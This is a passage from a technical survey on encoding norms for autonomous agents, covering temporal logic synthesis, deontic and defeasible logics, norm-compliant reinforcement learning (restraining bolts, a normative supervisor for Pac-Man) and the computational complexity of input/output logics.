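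Synthesis is the hardest of these tasks. The program has to build a controller whose every run satisfies the formula, whatever the patients and visitors do. Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1989 that this takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. A formula with n symbols can require an automaton with about 2ⁿ states to track what remains to be done, and that automaton may guess what will happen next. Because a controller can't guess, the guesses have to be removed, which can cause a second exponential increase. When n is 5, 2 to the power 2ⁿ is already over four billion.

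In 2006 Nir Piterman, Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar introduced a fragment called GR(1), short for "generalised reactivity of rank 1", that avoids the second increase. Its specifications combine starting conditions and rules about what may follow from one state to the next with a single implication:

(GFa₁ ∧ ... ∧ GFaₘ) → (GFg₁ ∧ ... ∧ GFgₙ)

GFp means that p is true infinitely often. If the environment makes each assumption a true infinitely often, the controller must achieve each goal g infinitely often. A program can solve such a specification in time polynomial in the number of states, but that number doubles with each added atom.

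Part (c) fits into GR(1) if the designer adds a counter for the hours since the oldest unreported leak and a rule that the counter must never exceed 24. But the list of goals can't include FG¬leak, "from some point on, the robot never leaks again". The goals also can't each have their own assumption, as in "if Ben keeps visiting, keep greeting him, and if the nurse keeps visiting, keep reporting to her", because a GR(1) formula has only one implication.

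### "Thou shalt" and "you will"

None of the formulas so far contains an operator for obligation. Governatori (2014) argues in *Thou Shalt is not You Will* that this may make LTL unsuitable for norms. People can violate an obligation without causing a contradiction, and they can sometimes remain within the law by compensating for the violation.

His example is a fictional privacy act with three sections:

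1. Nobody may collect personal information (A) without a court order (C).
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it (B) is a defence.
3. Nobody may collect medical information (D) unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

An obvious translation turns "A is forbidden" into G¬A. Permission is the absence of a prohibition, so "A is permitted" becomes ¬G¬A, which is equivalent to FA. The second section applies when A is forbidden and somebody does it anyway, which becomes G¬A ∧ A. This is a contradiction because "always" includes the present, so the rule about making amends never applies. Standard deontic logic doesn't have this particular problem, since O¬A and A are consistent.

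Governatori then repairs the translation by writing the exception for court orders into the condition of the first rule and adapting the connective ⊗ from his defeasible logic. In the adapted version, ¬A ⊗ B is true if A never happens, or if A happens and B happens at the same time or later. The other sections become C → FA, G¬A → G¬D and FA → FD.

Now suppose a company never has a court order, collects both kinds of information on Monday, and destroys the personal information on Tuesday without looking at it. All four formulas are true on this run, the third only because its condition, G¬A, is false on Monday. But the company had no permission to collect personal information, so it had none to collect medical information either. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges, and all considered collecting the medical information illegal.

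Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the translation is at fault. That someone may do A doesn't mean that they eventually will. They leave "obligatory" and "permitted" untranslated and write formulas that sort runs into three classes. Applied to parts (a) to (c) of the disclosure norm, their method gives:

- Fully compliant: G¬leak
- Weakly compliant: F leak ∧ G(leak → F≤24 t)
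- Violating: F(leak ∧ ¬F≤24 t)

Every run belongs to exactly one class, and the log above is a violating run. The formulas for the privacy act also classify the company's run correctly.

Governatori anticipated this reply. He concedes that he has refuted only one translation, but objects that somebody must first work out which norms apply and which runs violate them, so the temporal formulas only record the result. He seems right that somebody must do this work first, but the formulas are still useful because once a person has written the three above, a program can apply them to any number of logs.

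A designer can bring some of the reasoning into the formulas by adding atoms for permissions and violations. For the privacy act, these rules are enough:

- G(permA ↔ C)
- G(permD ↔ permA)
- G(((A ∧ ¬permA) ∨ (D ∧ ¬permD)) → violation)

On the company's run, permD is false on Monday, so collecting medical information makes "violation" true. This causes no contradiction because permD is an ordinary atom.

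LTL attaches no meaning to an atom that stands for an obligation. Unless the designer adds a rule for each case, atoms for "must tell Ana" and "must not tell Ana" can both be true, and a duty to do two things doesn't imply a duty to do each of them. A rule that uses ↔ to link permission to a court order also makes the order the only possible ground for permission, so someone has to rewrite the rule if a later law adds another. Another option is to keep the obligation operator O and combine it with temporal operators. *Governing Governance* (2017) describes several such temporal deontic logics, in which a typical obligation requires one thing to happen before another.

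### Which norms compile into temporal formulas

Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni (2022) prove in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* that no translation into LTL can express "obligatory" if the formula for a norm must be true on exactly the runs that comply with it. If a run complies with "p is obligatory", the formula for that obligation is true on the run. Its negation should mean "p is not obligatory", which is a permission. No run can violate a permission, so the run also complies with the negation. Both formulas must then be true on the same run, which is a contradiction. The proof depends on treating permissions as norms with which every run complies. It does not rule out the method of Alechina and colleagues, which describes compliant runs without translating "obligatory".

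Neufeld and colleagues automate that method. For every combination of atoms that can describe a state, their program uses a prover for defeasible deontic logic to determine what is obligatory there. If the state violates an obligation, the program adds a formula that forbids the combination.

For example, suppose that whoever is responsible for a room must save electricity when it is empty, and that turning the lights off counts as saving electricity. Only one of the four combinations of "lights on" and "empty" breaks the rule, so the output is G¬(on ∧ empty). Each call to the prover takes linear time, but 20 atoms require about a million calls. The program makes these calls only once, before the agent starts learning.

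The method works only for some systems of norms. Neufeld (2023), in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, sets out the limits:

| Kind of norm | Does it compile? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Obligations and prohibitions about states | Yes | Each forbidden combination becomes a formula |
| Rules of the form "X counts as Y" | Yes | The prover applies them first |
| Strong permissions and direct conflicts with a priority | Yes | The prover settles them first |
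| Norms about actions | Sometimes | The formula identifies an action only by the states before and after it |
| Contrary-to-duty obligations | Not adequately | A compliance formula makes one of the two duties redundant |
| Choices where every option breaks a norm | No | The formula can't rank the violations |

A game designed by Neufeld and colleagues shows the difficulty with actions. A merchant gathers wood and ore in a forest and takes them to market. In one version, the merchant may not cut wood if it already has some. The formula represents cutting as a move from "at a tree" to "at wood". If cut wood is already lying beside a tree, walking from the tree to the wood is the same move, so the formula forbids that too.

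Contrary-to-duty obligations are a more serious problem. The merchant must stay out of dangerous areas, where bandits attack it, but if it enters one, it must hand over its goods instead of fighting. A formula for full compliance forbids it to enter these areas, which makes the second duty redundant. It also traps the merchant in its home area, because every route out is dangerous. A formula for weak compliance makes the first duty redundant, and the most profitable route then goes through both dangerous areas. Neufeld and colleagues selected these routes by hand because the software for enforcing the formulas wasn't ready, so the example shows what the formulas allow but not what an agent would learn.

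The disclosure norm has the same structure. Part (c) never applies under full compliance, while under weak compliance the robot may leak Ana's record every day as long as it tells her within 24 hours. The hospital presumably wants the robot to avoid leaks and, failing that, to report them. LTL can describe each of the three classes of run, but it cannot state that one is better than another.

### Weights for conflicting norms

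One remedy is to attach numbers to the formulas. In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) do this for a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot. They model its surroundings as a Markov decision process, which specifies the robot's possible states, its actions, and the probability of each action's results.

Earlier planners had maximised the probability of satisfying all the formulas together. If the norms conflict, that probability is zero whatever the robot does, so the planner has no reason to prefer one policy over another. Kasenberg and Scheutz instead let the robot suspend any norm for a step at a cost equal to the norm's weight. While a norm is suspended, the automaton that tracks it stays in its current state. Their example has four norms:

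| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 |
| Don't talk to people while they are speaking | 5 |
| Avoid damage to yourself | 200 |
| Don't injure people or allow them to be injured | 40,000 |

Suppose a person is talking and about to walk into a room with a harmful mess. The robot receives a penalty of 5 for each step it interrupts her with a warning and 40,000 for letting her be injured, so it should interrupt.

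The drawback is that the planner has to combine every state of the world with every state of every norm's automaton. If each of the four automata had three states, there would be 81 times as many combinations as states of the world. A norm that covers every person needs a separate automaton for each person. Scheutz later acknowledged that this line of work was feasible only in small domains.

### Restraining bolts

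In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues proposed giving such an agent extra rewards for satisfying temporal formulas. They called this mechanism a "restraining bolt", after the device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. The formulas are written in a version of LTL for finite runs, and a small automaton tracks each one during training.

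Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, found that rewarding compliance with conditional norms can give an agent a reason to waste time. The agent complies with "at a tree, don't cut wood" whenever it is somewhere else, so it earns the reward at almost every step.

They illustrate this with a small map on which the merchant passes one dangerous area, a tree and a rock. Extracting a resource earns 50 points and selling it earns 100, and each step into the future reduces the value of a reward by a tenth. The merchant leaves the tree alone only if the reward for compliance exceeds about 103 points per step. It walks on, instead of lingering among the bandits to collect that reward, only if the reward is below 60, so no reward satisfies both conditions.

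Their solution is to penalise violations instead. For a duty with a deadline, the violation formula is true if the duty arises and the deadline arrives before the agent has fulfilled it. Part (c) becomes

F(leak ∧ (¬t U deadline))

where "deadline" is an atom that becomes true 24 hours after the leak. The formula records the order of events, and a clock outside it has to do the counting.

Neufeld and colleagues trained the merchant for 5,000 episodes on each of three sets of norms:

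| Norms | Penalties | What the merchant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out of danger; if attacked there, hand over your goods | 5 for entering; 120 for keeping the goods | It handed over its goods in the first dangerous area, which it couldn't avoid, and stayed out of the second |
| Don't cut wood unless you have none | 100 for cutting, with 100 returned if the exception applies | It cut wood once |
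| Reach the market before sunset | 50 for being late | It took a shorter, less profitable route |

Separate penalties keep both duties in force and so allow the first result, which a single compliance formula couldn't produce. The program also resets a norm's automaton after each violation, since otherwise the merchant could enter the second dangerous area without a further penalty. However, it isn't clear how much the 5-point penalty contributed. Entering the second area would also have obliged the merchant to give up whatever it was carrying, so avoiding it may have been profitable even without the penalty.

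Neufeld and colleagues set the penalties by trial and error, and the right values depend on the other rewards in the game. If a longer route earned enough extra points to offset the 50-point penalty, the merchant would learn to arrive late. The exception also works by arithmetic, with a reward that cancels the penalty. A normative supervisor, which is a theorem prover that runs alongside the agent, can instead derive which norms apply at each step, but this takes more computation during training.

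### Learning norms from shoppers

All these agents start with written norms. Scheutz and Little (2025), in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, try to extract norms from the behaviour of agents that already follow them. If every demonstrator takes the same action in a state, the learner treats that action as obligatory. If demonstrators take different actions, the learner treats those actions as permitted and all others as forbidden.

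Scheutz and Little tested this in a simulated supermarket, first on finding the shopping baskets. Of the shop's 437 possible positions, 88 are inaccessible or already at the goal. From 1,000 demonstrations, the learner derived an obligatory action for 278 of the other 349 (80%), so it had little left to learn. It completed the task nearly every time from the start of training, while an ordinary reinforcement learner needed about 1,500 episodes to do well. They report that their learner violated no norms.

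Most of these "obligations" are probably just efficient steps towards the baskets, and Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an apparently obligatory action may merely be the best one. The demonstrations came from a reinforcement learner they had already trained with a penalty for each violation, so someone still had to program the norms into the simulation. A second algorithm looks for changes that different shopping trips have in common. From two trips, it inferred that shoppers are obliged to get a basket, pay and leave, but also to put something in the basket.

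The learned constraints are also much less expressive than LTL. For the basket task, they form a table that assigns actions to positions without taking earlier steps into account. One of the supermarket's norms forbids shoppers from standing near the exit for too long. If both "north" and "south" are permitted there, a learner could step back and forth indefinitely and break the norm without taking a forbidden action. To enforce a limit of 24 steps, the table would have to include how long the shopper has been near the exit as well as her position.

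## Defeasible deontic logic in a game-playing agent

The temporal formulas of the previous section specify which runs comply with a set of norms, but a prover for defeasible deontic logic first had to determine which norms apply. An agent can instead query the prover while it acts. Exceptions and contrary-to-duty obligations then keep their original form, and the designer can change a norm without retraining the agent. This is practical because a program can compute every conclusion of the logic in linear time.

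### Arguments and counter-arguments

A theory in this logic is built from literals, which are atoms and negated atoms. It has five ingredients:

- Facts are literals that hold beyond dispute, such as "Ana consents".
- A strict rule (→) yields its conclusion whenever its conditions hold.
- A defeasible rule (⇒) yields its conclusion unless an opposing rule blocks it.
- A defeater (⇝) can block an opposing conclusion but cannot establish its own.
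- The superiority relation (>) lists which rule wins when two rules conflict.

Some rules yield obligations. Others, called constitutive rules, define what counts as what, as in "emailing the record counts as disclosing it".

Let d stand for "the robot discloses Ana's record to Ben", c for "Ana consents" and t for "the robot tells Ana". Without the deadline, parts (a), (b) and (c) of the disclosure norm become rules r₁, r₂ and r₃. The fourth rule is an addition and uses s for "a court has sealed the record".

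- r₁: ⇒ O¬d
- r₂: c ⇝ Od
- r₃: d, O¬d ⇒ Ot
- r₄: s ⇒ O¬d, with r₄ > r₂

Rule r₂ is a defeater, so Ana's consent lifts the ban without obliging the robot to disclose anything. Rule r₃ applies when the robot discloses the record although it must not. The condition "d, ¬c" would follow the wording of (c) more closely, but an exception to r₁ would then cancel the duty to tell Ana only if it were also added to r₃.

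Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, describe a proof in this logic as an argument with three phases:

1. Find a strict or defeasible rule for the conclusion whose conditions all hold.
2. List the counter-arguments, which are the rules for the opposite conclusion.
3. Rebut each counter-argument, either by showing that one of its conditions fails or by finding a stronger rule for the original conclusion whose conditions hold.

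Suppose the robot discloses the record without Ana's consent. Rule r₁ has no conditions, so it provides an argument for O¬d. The only opposing rule, r₂, does not apply because Ana has not consented. The prover therefore derives O¬d. Both conditions of r₃ now hold and no rule opposes it, so the robot must tell Ana.

| Facts | What happens to the ban | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| d, ¬c | r₂ fails, so O¬d holds | The robot has broken the rule and must tell Ana |
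| d, c | r₂ blocks r₁, and no stronger rule applies | The disclosure is permitted, and r₃ does not apply |
| d, c, s | r₄ defeats r₂, so O¬d holds | The robot has broken the rule and must tell Ana |

If the facts don't mention consent, r₂ fails and the ban stands, which is the cautious result. Treating missing facts as false is riskier for r₄, because the robot will assume that no court has sealed the record unless somebody tells it otherwise.

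When two obligations conflict and neither rule is stronger, the prover derives neither obligation, so the conflict can't lead to arbitrary conclusions, as it did in standard deontic logic. Chisholm's paradox doesn't arise either. Its awkward sentence, "if the robot doesn't disclose, it must not tell Ana about a leak", becomes ¬d ⇒ O¬t, which does not apply once the robot has disclosed the record.

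### Where the linear time comes from

Michael Maher proved in 2001 that computing all the conclusions of a theory in propositional defeasible logic takes time linear in the theory's size, and the paper on strong and weak permissions extended the result to obligations. Size here is the number of rules plus the number of literals that occur in them.

The algorithm resembles the one for Horn clauses. Maher first translates defeaters and priorities into ordinary defeasible rules, which enlarges the theory only by a constant factor. The program then repeatedly simplifies the translated theory. When it proves a literal, it removes that literal from the conditions of every rule. When it refutes a literal, it deletes every rule that has it as a condition. The program can draw a defeasible conclusion once a rule for it has no conditions left and no rule for the opposite remains. Since the program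 never restores anything it has removed, the size of the theory limits the number of steps.

This works only because the language is so limited. Each rule has a single literal as its conclusion, so the program can find all the counter-arguments by looking up the opposite literal. If a rule could conclude "the robot must tell Ana or her guardian", the program would have to consider how that disjunction interacts with other rules and might have to examine each case separately. Facts can't be disjunctions either. Suppose the ward's log shows that Ana or her guardian consented but not which, and that either consent would lift the ban. The robot would be allowed to disclose the record in both cases, but the ban remains because the log entry isn't a literal and so can't enter the theory as a fact.

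The logic has no nested obligations, quantifiers or knowledge operators. Part (d) needs the statement "the robot knows that p is false", but the logic can only represent it as an atom with no connection to p.

### The price of full formulas

Default logic, which Raymond Reiter published in 1980, drops the restriction to literals. Piazza and Sabatini (2025), in *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, write a default as

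B : C₁, ..., Cₙ / D

A default allows D to be concluded if B is provable and none of ¬C₁, ..., ¬Cₙ is. B, D and each Cᵢ can be any propositional formulas. For example, "If Ana consents, the robot may disclose, provided it is consistent to assume that no court has sealed the record" is a default with one C.

Different selections of defaults can support different conclusions, so a program may have to search for a suitable selection. With 30 defaults there are over a billion selections. For each selection it tries, the program also has to establish that certain formulas have no proof, which is itself an NP-complete problem. Georg Gottlob proved in 1992 that deciding whether at least one acceptable selection supports a given conclusion is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. That level contains the problems that would be in NP, or in co-NP, if a program could solve any NP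 problem in a single step. It lies inside PSPACE, and most complexity theorists believe it is larger than NP.

Quantifiers make the problem much harder. To apply a first-order default, a program has to confirm that a formula has no proof, and no algorithm can do this in every case. Reiter showed that the conclusions of first-order default theories are not even semi-decidable. The philosopher Thomas Powers raised this problem in 2006 for a machine that would follow Kant's categorical imperative, because testing a maxim relies on commonsense rules that have exceptions.

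### A vegan Pac-Man

*A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) introduced the normative supervisor, an alternative to restraining bolts mentioned in the previous section. The 2022 paper tests it more fully. Its agent plays Pac-Man, a computer game in which the player moves through a maze, eats food pellets and avoids two ghosts. Each pellet earns 10 points, clearing the maze earns 500, and each move loses 1. After Pac-Man eats one of two "power pellets", the ghosts become scared for a while, and he can eat them for 200 points each. The vegan version of the game forbids eating ghosts.

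The supervisor works between the agent's observation of the maze and its choice of a move:

1. The agent reports where everyone is, whether the ghosts are scared, and which moves are possible.
2. A translator turns this report into facts and adds the constitutive rules that matter in the current position.
3. A prover called SPINdle derives which moves are forbidden, and the supervisor removes them.
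4. The agent chooses the remaining move that its training predicts will earn the most points.
5. If every move is forbidden, the supervisor looks for the lesser evil.

The vegan norm itself is the rule ⇒ O¬eat. But the agent can only move north, south, east or west, or stop, so the supervisor needs further rules to link eating to moving. One of them is

scared, ghost-in-range-to-the-north, O¬eat ⇒ O¬North

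"In range" is defined cautiously to include any cell from which the ghost could meet Pac-Man on his next move. The maze has 220 cells, so writing out the range rules in advance for every position, move and ghost could take up to about 11,000 rules. The translator instead grounds the rules as needed, generating the relevant ones at each turn, which kept the theory below about 50 rules most of the time. On a laptop, SPINdle took 1.1 milliseconds on average to compute the conclusions, and at most 97 milliseconds.

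To find the lesser evil, the supervisor adds "this move is obligatory" to the theory for each possible move in turn. It scores each move by subtracting the number of rules the addition defeats from the number that apply, and keeps the highest-scoring moves. Neufeld and colleagues took the idea from Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher who discussed conflicts between the commands of the Vedas. Finding the lesser evil took 46 milliseconds on average. The score treats all rules alike, so splitting one norm into three rules can triple its influence.

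### What happened in the games

The agent learned from 250 games and then played 1,000 with each set of norms. Neufeld and colleagues used two trained policies, a "hungry" one that learned to chase scared ghosts and a "safe" one that avoids all ghosts because it learned without distinguishing scared ones from dangerous ones.

| Norms | Policy | Games won | Mean score | Blue and orange ghosts eaten per game |
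|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hungry | 90.9% | 1,608 | 0.87, 0.87 |
| None | Safe | 90.5% | 1,208 | 0.007, 0.06 |
| Vegan | Hungry | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.023, 0.02 |
| Vegan | Safe | 91.4% | 1,217 | 0.005, 0.015 |
| Vegetarian (only blue ghosts forbidden) | Hungry | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0, 0.79 |
| All-or-nothing | Hungry | 91.4% | 1,232 | 0.048, 0.049 |
| Switch | Hungry | 90.6% | 1,216 | 0.025, 0.043 |
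| Vegan, cautious | Hungry | 13.9% | 28 | 0, 0 |
| Vegan, over-cautious | Hungry | 0% | −175 | 0, 0 |

Over 1,000 games, the supervisor reduced the number of ghosts the hungry agent ate from about 1,740 to 43, and the agent won as often as before. The safe agent ate 67 without a supervisor and had almost the same mean score as the supervised hungry agent, so ordinary training does nearly as well for a single ban. The supervisor's advantage is that turning a vegan agent into a vegetarian one requires deleting only one rule, while a trained policy would have to be retrained.

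The remaining vegan violations come from positions where Pac-Man has no permitted move. Neufeld and colleagues prove there are only two kinds of such positions. In one, Pac-Man is caught between two scared ghosts, and in the other, a single ghost blocks the only way out of a dead end. They identified these positions from the facts and rules that the supervisor logged for each violation.

The log also showed that the supervisor's facts could go out of date before a move was completed. In a preliminary run of 100 games, the vegetarian agent ate a blue ghost without breaking any rule. Pac-Man and the ghost had entered a power pellet's cell on the same turn, and the game made the ghost scared just before it settled the collision. The ghost had not been scared when the supervisor checked the move, so its verdict was correct given the facts it had. Extra rules that kept Pac-Man away from power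 pellets when a ghost was near fixed the problem. In the longer test, a better-trained agent never got into this situation, even without the extra rules.

The "cautious" norms show the drawback of separating the supervisor from the learning. They forbid Pac-Man to eat power pellets, and he won only 13.9% of his games, even though he doesn't need power pellets to win. Each forbidden cell gave the ghosts another place to trap him. His policy also kept ranking the forbidden move first and sometimes ranked stopping second, so he stood still until something changed or a ghost ate him. The "over-cautious" norms closed off whole regions of the maze, including pellets he needed, and he lost every game.

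Two sets of norms used defeaters to grant permissions after a violation. Under "all-or-nothing", once Pac-Man has eaten a ghost, he may eat any others. Under "switch", he may eat only others of the same colour. He committed 55 violations and ate 97 ghosts under "all-or-nothing", and committed 57 and ate 68 under "switch". Neufeld and colleagues call the violation rate significantly higher than in the plain vegan game, and suggest that the points earned after a first violation encouraged the learner to enter positions where it would have to commit one. That danger is plausible, but the plain vegan agent ate 43 ghosts and so committed at most 43 violations, and a difference of 12 or 14 in 1,000 games could easily be due to chance.

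They tested a contrary-to-duty obligation on one recorded position in which every move was forbidden. The added rule required Pac-Man to stand still if he ate a ghost. The supervisor then recommended only "stop", because moving east or west would have broken two norms instead of one. The test confirms that the logic can handle such a rule, but a single position is little evidence of how an agent would behave over a whole game.

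### Norms the agent could not learn

A supervisor that checks one move at a time cannot plan around a prohibition. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that takes a one-way street leading to a private road. By the time the supervisor first intervenes, the car can only trespass or reverse illegally.

An earlier method addressed this by using the supervisor during training. The agent received a separate reward of −1 whenever it broke a norm, and it compared actions by this reward before considering points. The size of the penalty therefore didn't matter, unlike in a restraining bolt. However, the method still failed for two kinds of norm.

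Contrary-to-duty obligations were one difficulty. The merchant from the previous section could not avoid the first dangerous area, and once there, it broke a norm whatever it did. Fighting the bandits and handing over its goods each carried a penalty of 1, so it learned to fight because that let it keep the goods.

The other difficulty came from a duty that the agent could fulfil in two ways. The merchant's norms oblige it to "negotiate" when attacked, and unloading its goods counts as negotiating. Suppose that singing does too. The supervisor could only judge a move by deriving a duty or a ban for that move, so it would need one rule from "must negotiate" to "must unload" and another from "must negotiate" to "must sing". The merchant can do only one thing at a time, so a duty to do either would imply a ban on the other. "Negotiate" here means "unload or sing", and the logic doesn't allow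 a disjunction inside an obligation.

Neufeld avoids the disjunction by changing the definition of a violation. The program adds the proposed action to the facts, derives what that action counts as, and looks for obligations whose content it cannot prove. Whether the merchant sings or unloads, the program proves "negotiate", so neither action violates the duty. The rules still contain only literals.

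The new definition also lets the program count violations. In the dangerous area, fighting violates two norms and unloading violates one. The revised agent first minimises the expected number of steps at which it breaks any norm, with later steps counting for less. It then prefers the action that breaks the fewest norms at the current step, and considers points last. Under this ordering, the merchant unloaded its goods. On another map, it entered a dangerous area because the way around it led through two others.

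Since the first criterion in this ordering counts steps, the agent would, oddly, rather break three norms in one step than one norm in each of two steps, other things being equal. All violations also have the same weight. Neufeld proposes weights as future work and acknowledges that the supervisor cannot handle temporal obligations, such as the deadline in part (c).

Calling the prover at every step of training is slow, even though each call takes linear time. Neufeld therefore computes the number of violations in advance for every combination of relevant atoms and actions. Building this table took 484 milliseconds for the merchant. Training for 3,000 episodes then took 21 milliseconds, compared with 4,542 milliseconds with a prover call at every step. After roughly 330 episodes, the table has saved more time than it took to build. But it doubles with each atom that the norms mention, so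 the method suits small sets of norms.

### Will the verdict survive new facts?

Computing what follows from the known facts takes linear time. A robot may also need to know whether further facts could change its verdict. If Ana has consented, the rules above permit the disclosure, but a court order would reverse this. If she has refused, the ban stands whatever else turns out to be true, because none of the four rules lifts it without her consent.

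Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, in *Stable Normative Explanations* (2022), call a set of facts stable for a conclusion if the conclusion still follows no matter what other facts consistent with the set are added. The added facts must be literals that no rule can derive, which may include obligations imported from another legal system. The paper proves that deciding whether a set is stable is co-NP-complete.

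A short proof that a conclusion is unstable is easy to check. The proof consists of additional facts, such as "a court has sealed the record", and the prover confirms in polynomial time that the conclusion no longer follows. To establish stability, a program may have to rule out every possible addition. Forty open yes-or-no questions have about a trillion complete sets of answers, and the logic's speed only makes each check faster.

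Ideally, a robot that can ask questions before it acts would stop asking as soon as no answer could change the verdict. Recognising that point is the stability problem. Governatori and colleagues conclude that an automated system that questions people to determine their legal status is not feasible in general without additional heuristics. A hospital with only a few possible exceptions to its rules could still test every combination of them.

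### Recovering the missing formulas

Two recent proposals allow norms with more complex content. Piazza and Sabatini extend default logic with obligations and permissions whose conditions and conclusions can be any propositional formula, so the duty to "tell Ana or her guardian" needs no special atom. Each proof step carries a record of what the premises must and must not entail. In one of their examples, a man who prays ought to wear tefillin (small leather boxes containing scripture) unless it is night. The record for this norm lists "it is night" as something the premises must not entail, so a program can check for the exception at the step where it uses the norm.

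If one norm requires the robot to tell Ben and another forbids it, with no priority between them, defeasible deontic logic yields neither obligation. Piazza and Sabatini's logic accepts both, each in a separate consistent set of commitments. They argue that a more sceptical approach would exclude viable obligations too early. A robot using their logic would still need a way to choose between the sets.

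They describe their approach as "computationally more efficient" than traditional deontic logics and input/output logics, which treat norms as rules that turn facts into obligations, but its worst case is well above linear time. When the C of each default is the same formula as its conclusion D, their definition of an acceptable selection agrees with Reiter's, and Gottlob's hardness proof holds for defaults of this kind. Deciding what follows is therefore at least as hard as the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. The approach could still be more efficient than KD, which is PSPACE-complete, but not more efficient than defeasible deontic logic.

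*Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (Parent, 2026) starts instead from logics that rank worlds, such as system E. These handle violations well but have trouble with exceptions. Suppose the robot must not disclose Ana's record, but must give it to Ben if she asks. The robot discloses nothing in the best worlds overall, but it does disclose the record in the best worlds where Ana asks. So Ana doesn't ask in any of the best worlds overall, and the logic implies that she ought not to ask. This doesn't follow in defeasible deontic logic, because no rule is about whether she should ask.

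Parent removes this conclusion by using two rankings, one for how good a world is and another for how normal it is. A world where the robot follows the exception can then be just as good as one where the exception never arises. He also derives priorities from the norms themselves. One norm overrides another if three conditions hold:

- The agent cannot fulfil both.
- The first norm has a more specific condition.
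- That condition is compatible with fulfilling the second norm.

The third condition ensures that a contrary-to-duty obligation does not count as an exception. For example, "if you kill, kill gently" does not override "do not kill", because it applies only to someone who violates the ban.

With defeasible deontic logic, whoever writes the rules has to add r₄ > r₂ by hand and reconsider the list of priorities whenever the hospital adds a rule. Parent's method saves that work, but it compares the conditions of two norms by testing whether one propositional formula entails another. That test alone is co-NP-complete, while the defeasible prover only has to look up a priority already written down.

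## How much logic real rule texts need

Researchers invented most of the norms discussed so far to test a logic. Laws and institutional policies are better evidence of how much expressiveness a machine needs, because nobody drafted them with a logic in mind. One project has formalised the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and another has formalised a university's policies. The GDPR project uses a version of input/output logic, a family of logics that David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000.

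### Norms as pairs

In input/output logic, a norm is a pair (a, x), which reads "given a, x is obligatory". Both a and x are ordinary propositional formulas, but the pair is not a formula. It has no truth value, and no connective or operator can apply to it. *On the Complexity of Input/Output Logic* (Sun and Robaldo, 2017) gives the philosophical reason: people can obey or break a norm, but it makes no sense to call the norm true or false.

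The simplest system, OUT₁, turns facts into obligations in three steps:

1. Work out everything that follows from the facts.
2. For every pair (a, x) whose condition a is among those consequences, collect x.
3. Output everything that follows from the collected formulas.

OUT₂ adds reasoning by cases. Suppose the robot must call a guardian if Ana is a minor, and also if she is unconscious. The robot knows that one of these is true but not which. OUT₁ outputs nothing, while OUT₂ outputs the duty to call. Defeasible deontic logic cannot accept "Ana is a minor or unconscious" as a fact, because its facts have to be literals.

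OUT₃ instead lets outputs serve as new inputs. Suppose a robot that leaks a record must tell Ana, and a robot that leaks a record and tells Ana must file a report. After a leak, OUT₁ yields only the duty to tell her, but OUT₃ also yields the duty to file. The duty to file makes sense only if the robot does tell her, because otherwise the report would describe a conversation that didn't happen. OUT₄ combines both additions.

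All four systems keep one odd inference from standard deontic logic. A duty to tell Ana implies a duty to either tell Ana or wipe the log, because step 3 outputs everything that logically follows.

### What the pairs cost

The basic problem is to decide whether a given obligation follows from the norms and the facts. Sun and Robaldo proved that this problem is co-NP-complete for OUT₁, OUT₂ and OUT₄, the same as validity in propositional logic, but they could not settle OUT₃. Ciabattoni and Rozplokhas (2023) proved in *Streamlining Input/Output Logics with Sequent Calculi* that it is co-NP-complete for all four.

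Their proof shows that whenever an obligation does not follow, a short counterexample exists. The counterexample divides the n norms into triggered and untriggered ones and describes at most n + 2 worlds. In the ideal world, every triggered norm is fulfilled but the supposed obligation is not. The other worlds are possible versions of the real world, and they show that the facts do not guarantee the conditions of the untriggered norms.

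A program can therefore give each atom one copy per world and encode the whole question as a single propositional formula. For OUT₁ and OUT₃, a code with 100 norms and 50 atoms needs about 5,100 copies, which is a small number for a modern solver. *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (2025) uses a similar approach. One of its test inputs concerns a real dispute over whether Germany's constitutional court must follow the European Court of Justice on the European Central Bank's bond purchases.

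Sun and Robaldo conclude that logics based on norms are computationally superior to logics based on possible worlds, noting that modal logic is PSPACE-complete. The comparison is not quite fair. Ciabattoni and Rozplokhas translate all four systems into modal logics, including standard deontic logic, using only formulas in which no modal operator occurs inside another. Satisfiability for such formulas is NP-complete in the basic modal logic K, a result that Sun and Robaldo use in their own proofs. The lower complexity seems to come from giving up nested obligations, which a possible-worlds logic could also do.

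Handling violations takes more logic. In OUT₃ and OUT₄, breaking one norm triggers all the others. If the robot leaks when it must not, the output "no leak" is fed back as an input and contradicts the facts. Every norm's condition then follows from the contradiction. Makinson and van der Torre address this by keeping only the largest sets of norms whose output is consistent with the facts. After a leak, this removes the ban on leaking but keeps the duty to tell Ana.

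Sometimes there are several such sets. In an example that Sun and Robaldo repeat, Bob must be invited to dinner if Alice is, Carol must be invited if Bob is, and Alice must not be invited if Carol is. Alice has an invitation. Any two of these norms are consistent with that fact, but all three together are not. If one supporting set is enough to make something obligatory, the host must invite Bob and Carol. If every set must support it, the host need not invite either of them. Under both rules, deciding what is obligatory is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, as it is in the default logic of the previous section.

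The logic also has three kinds of permission. Negative permission is the weak permission described in the first section, and the other two are interpretations of strong permission.

| Permission | When an act has it | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | The norms do not forbid the act | NP-complete |
| Static | The act follows from the obligations together with one explicit permission | co-NP-complete |
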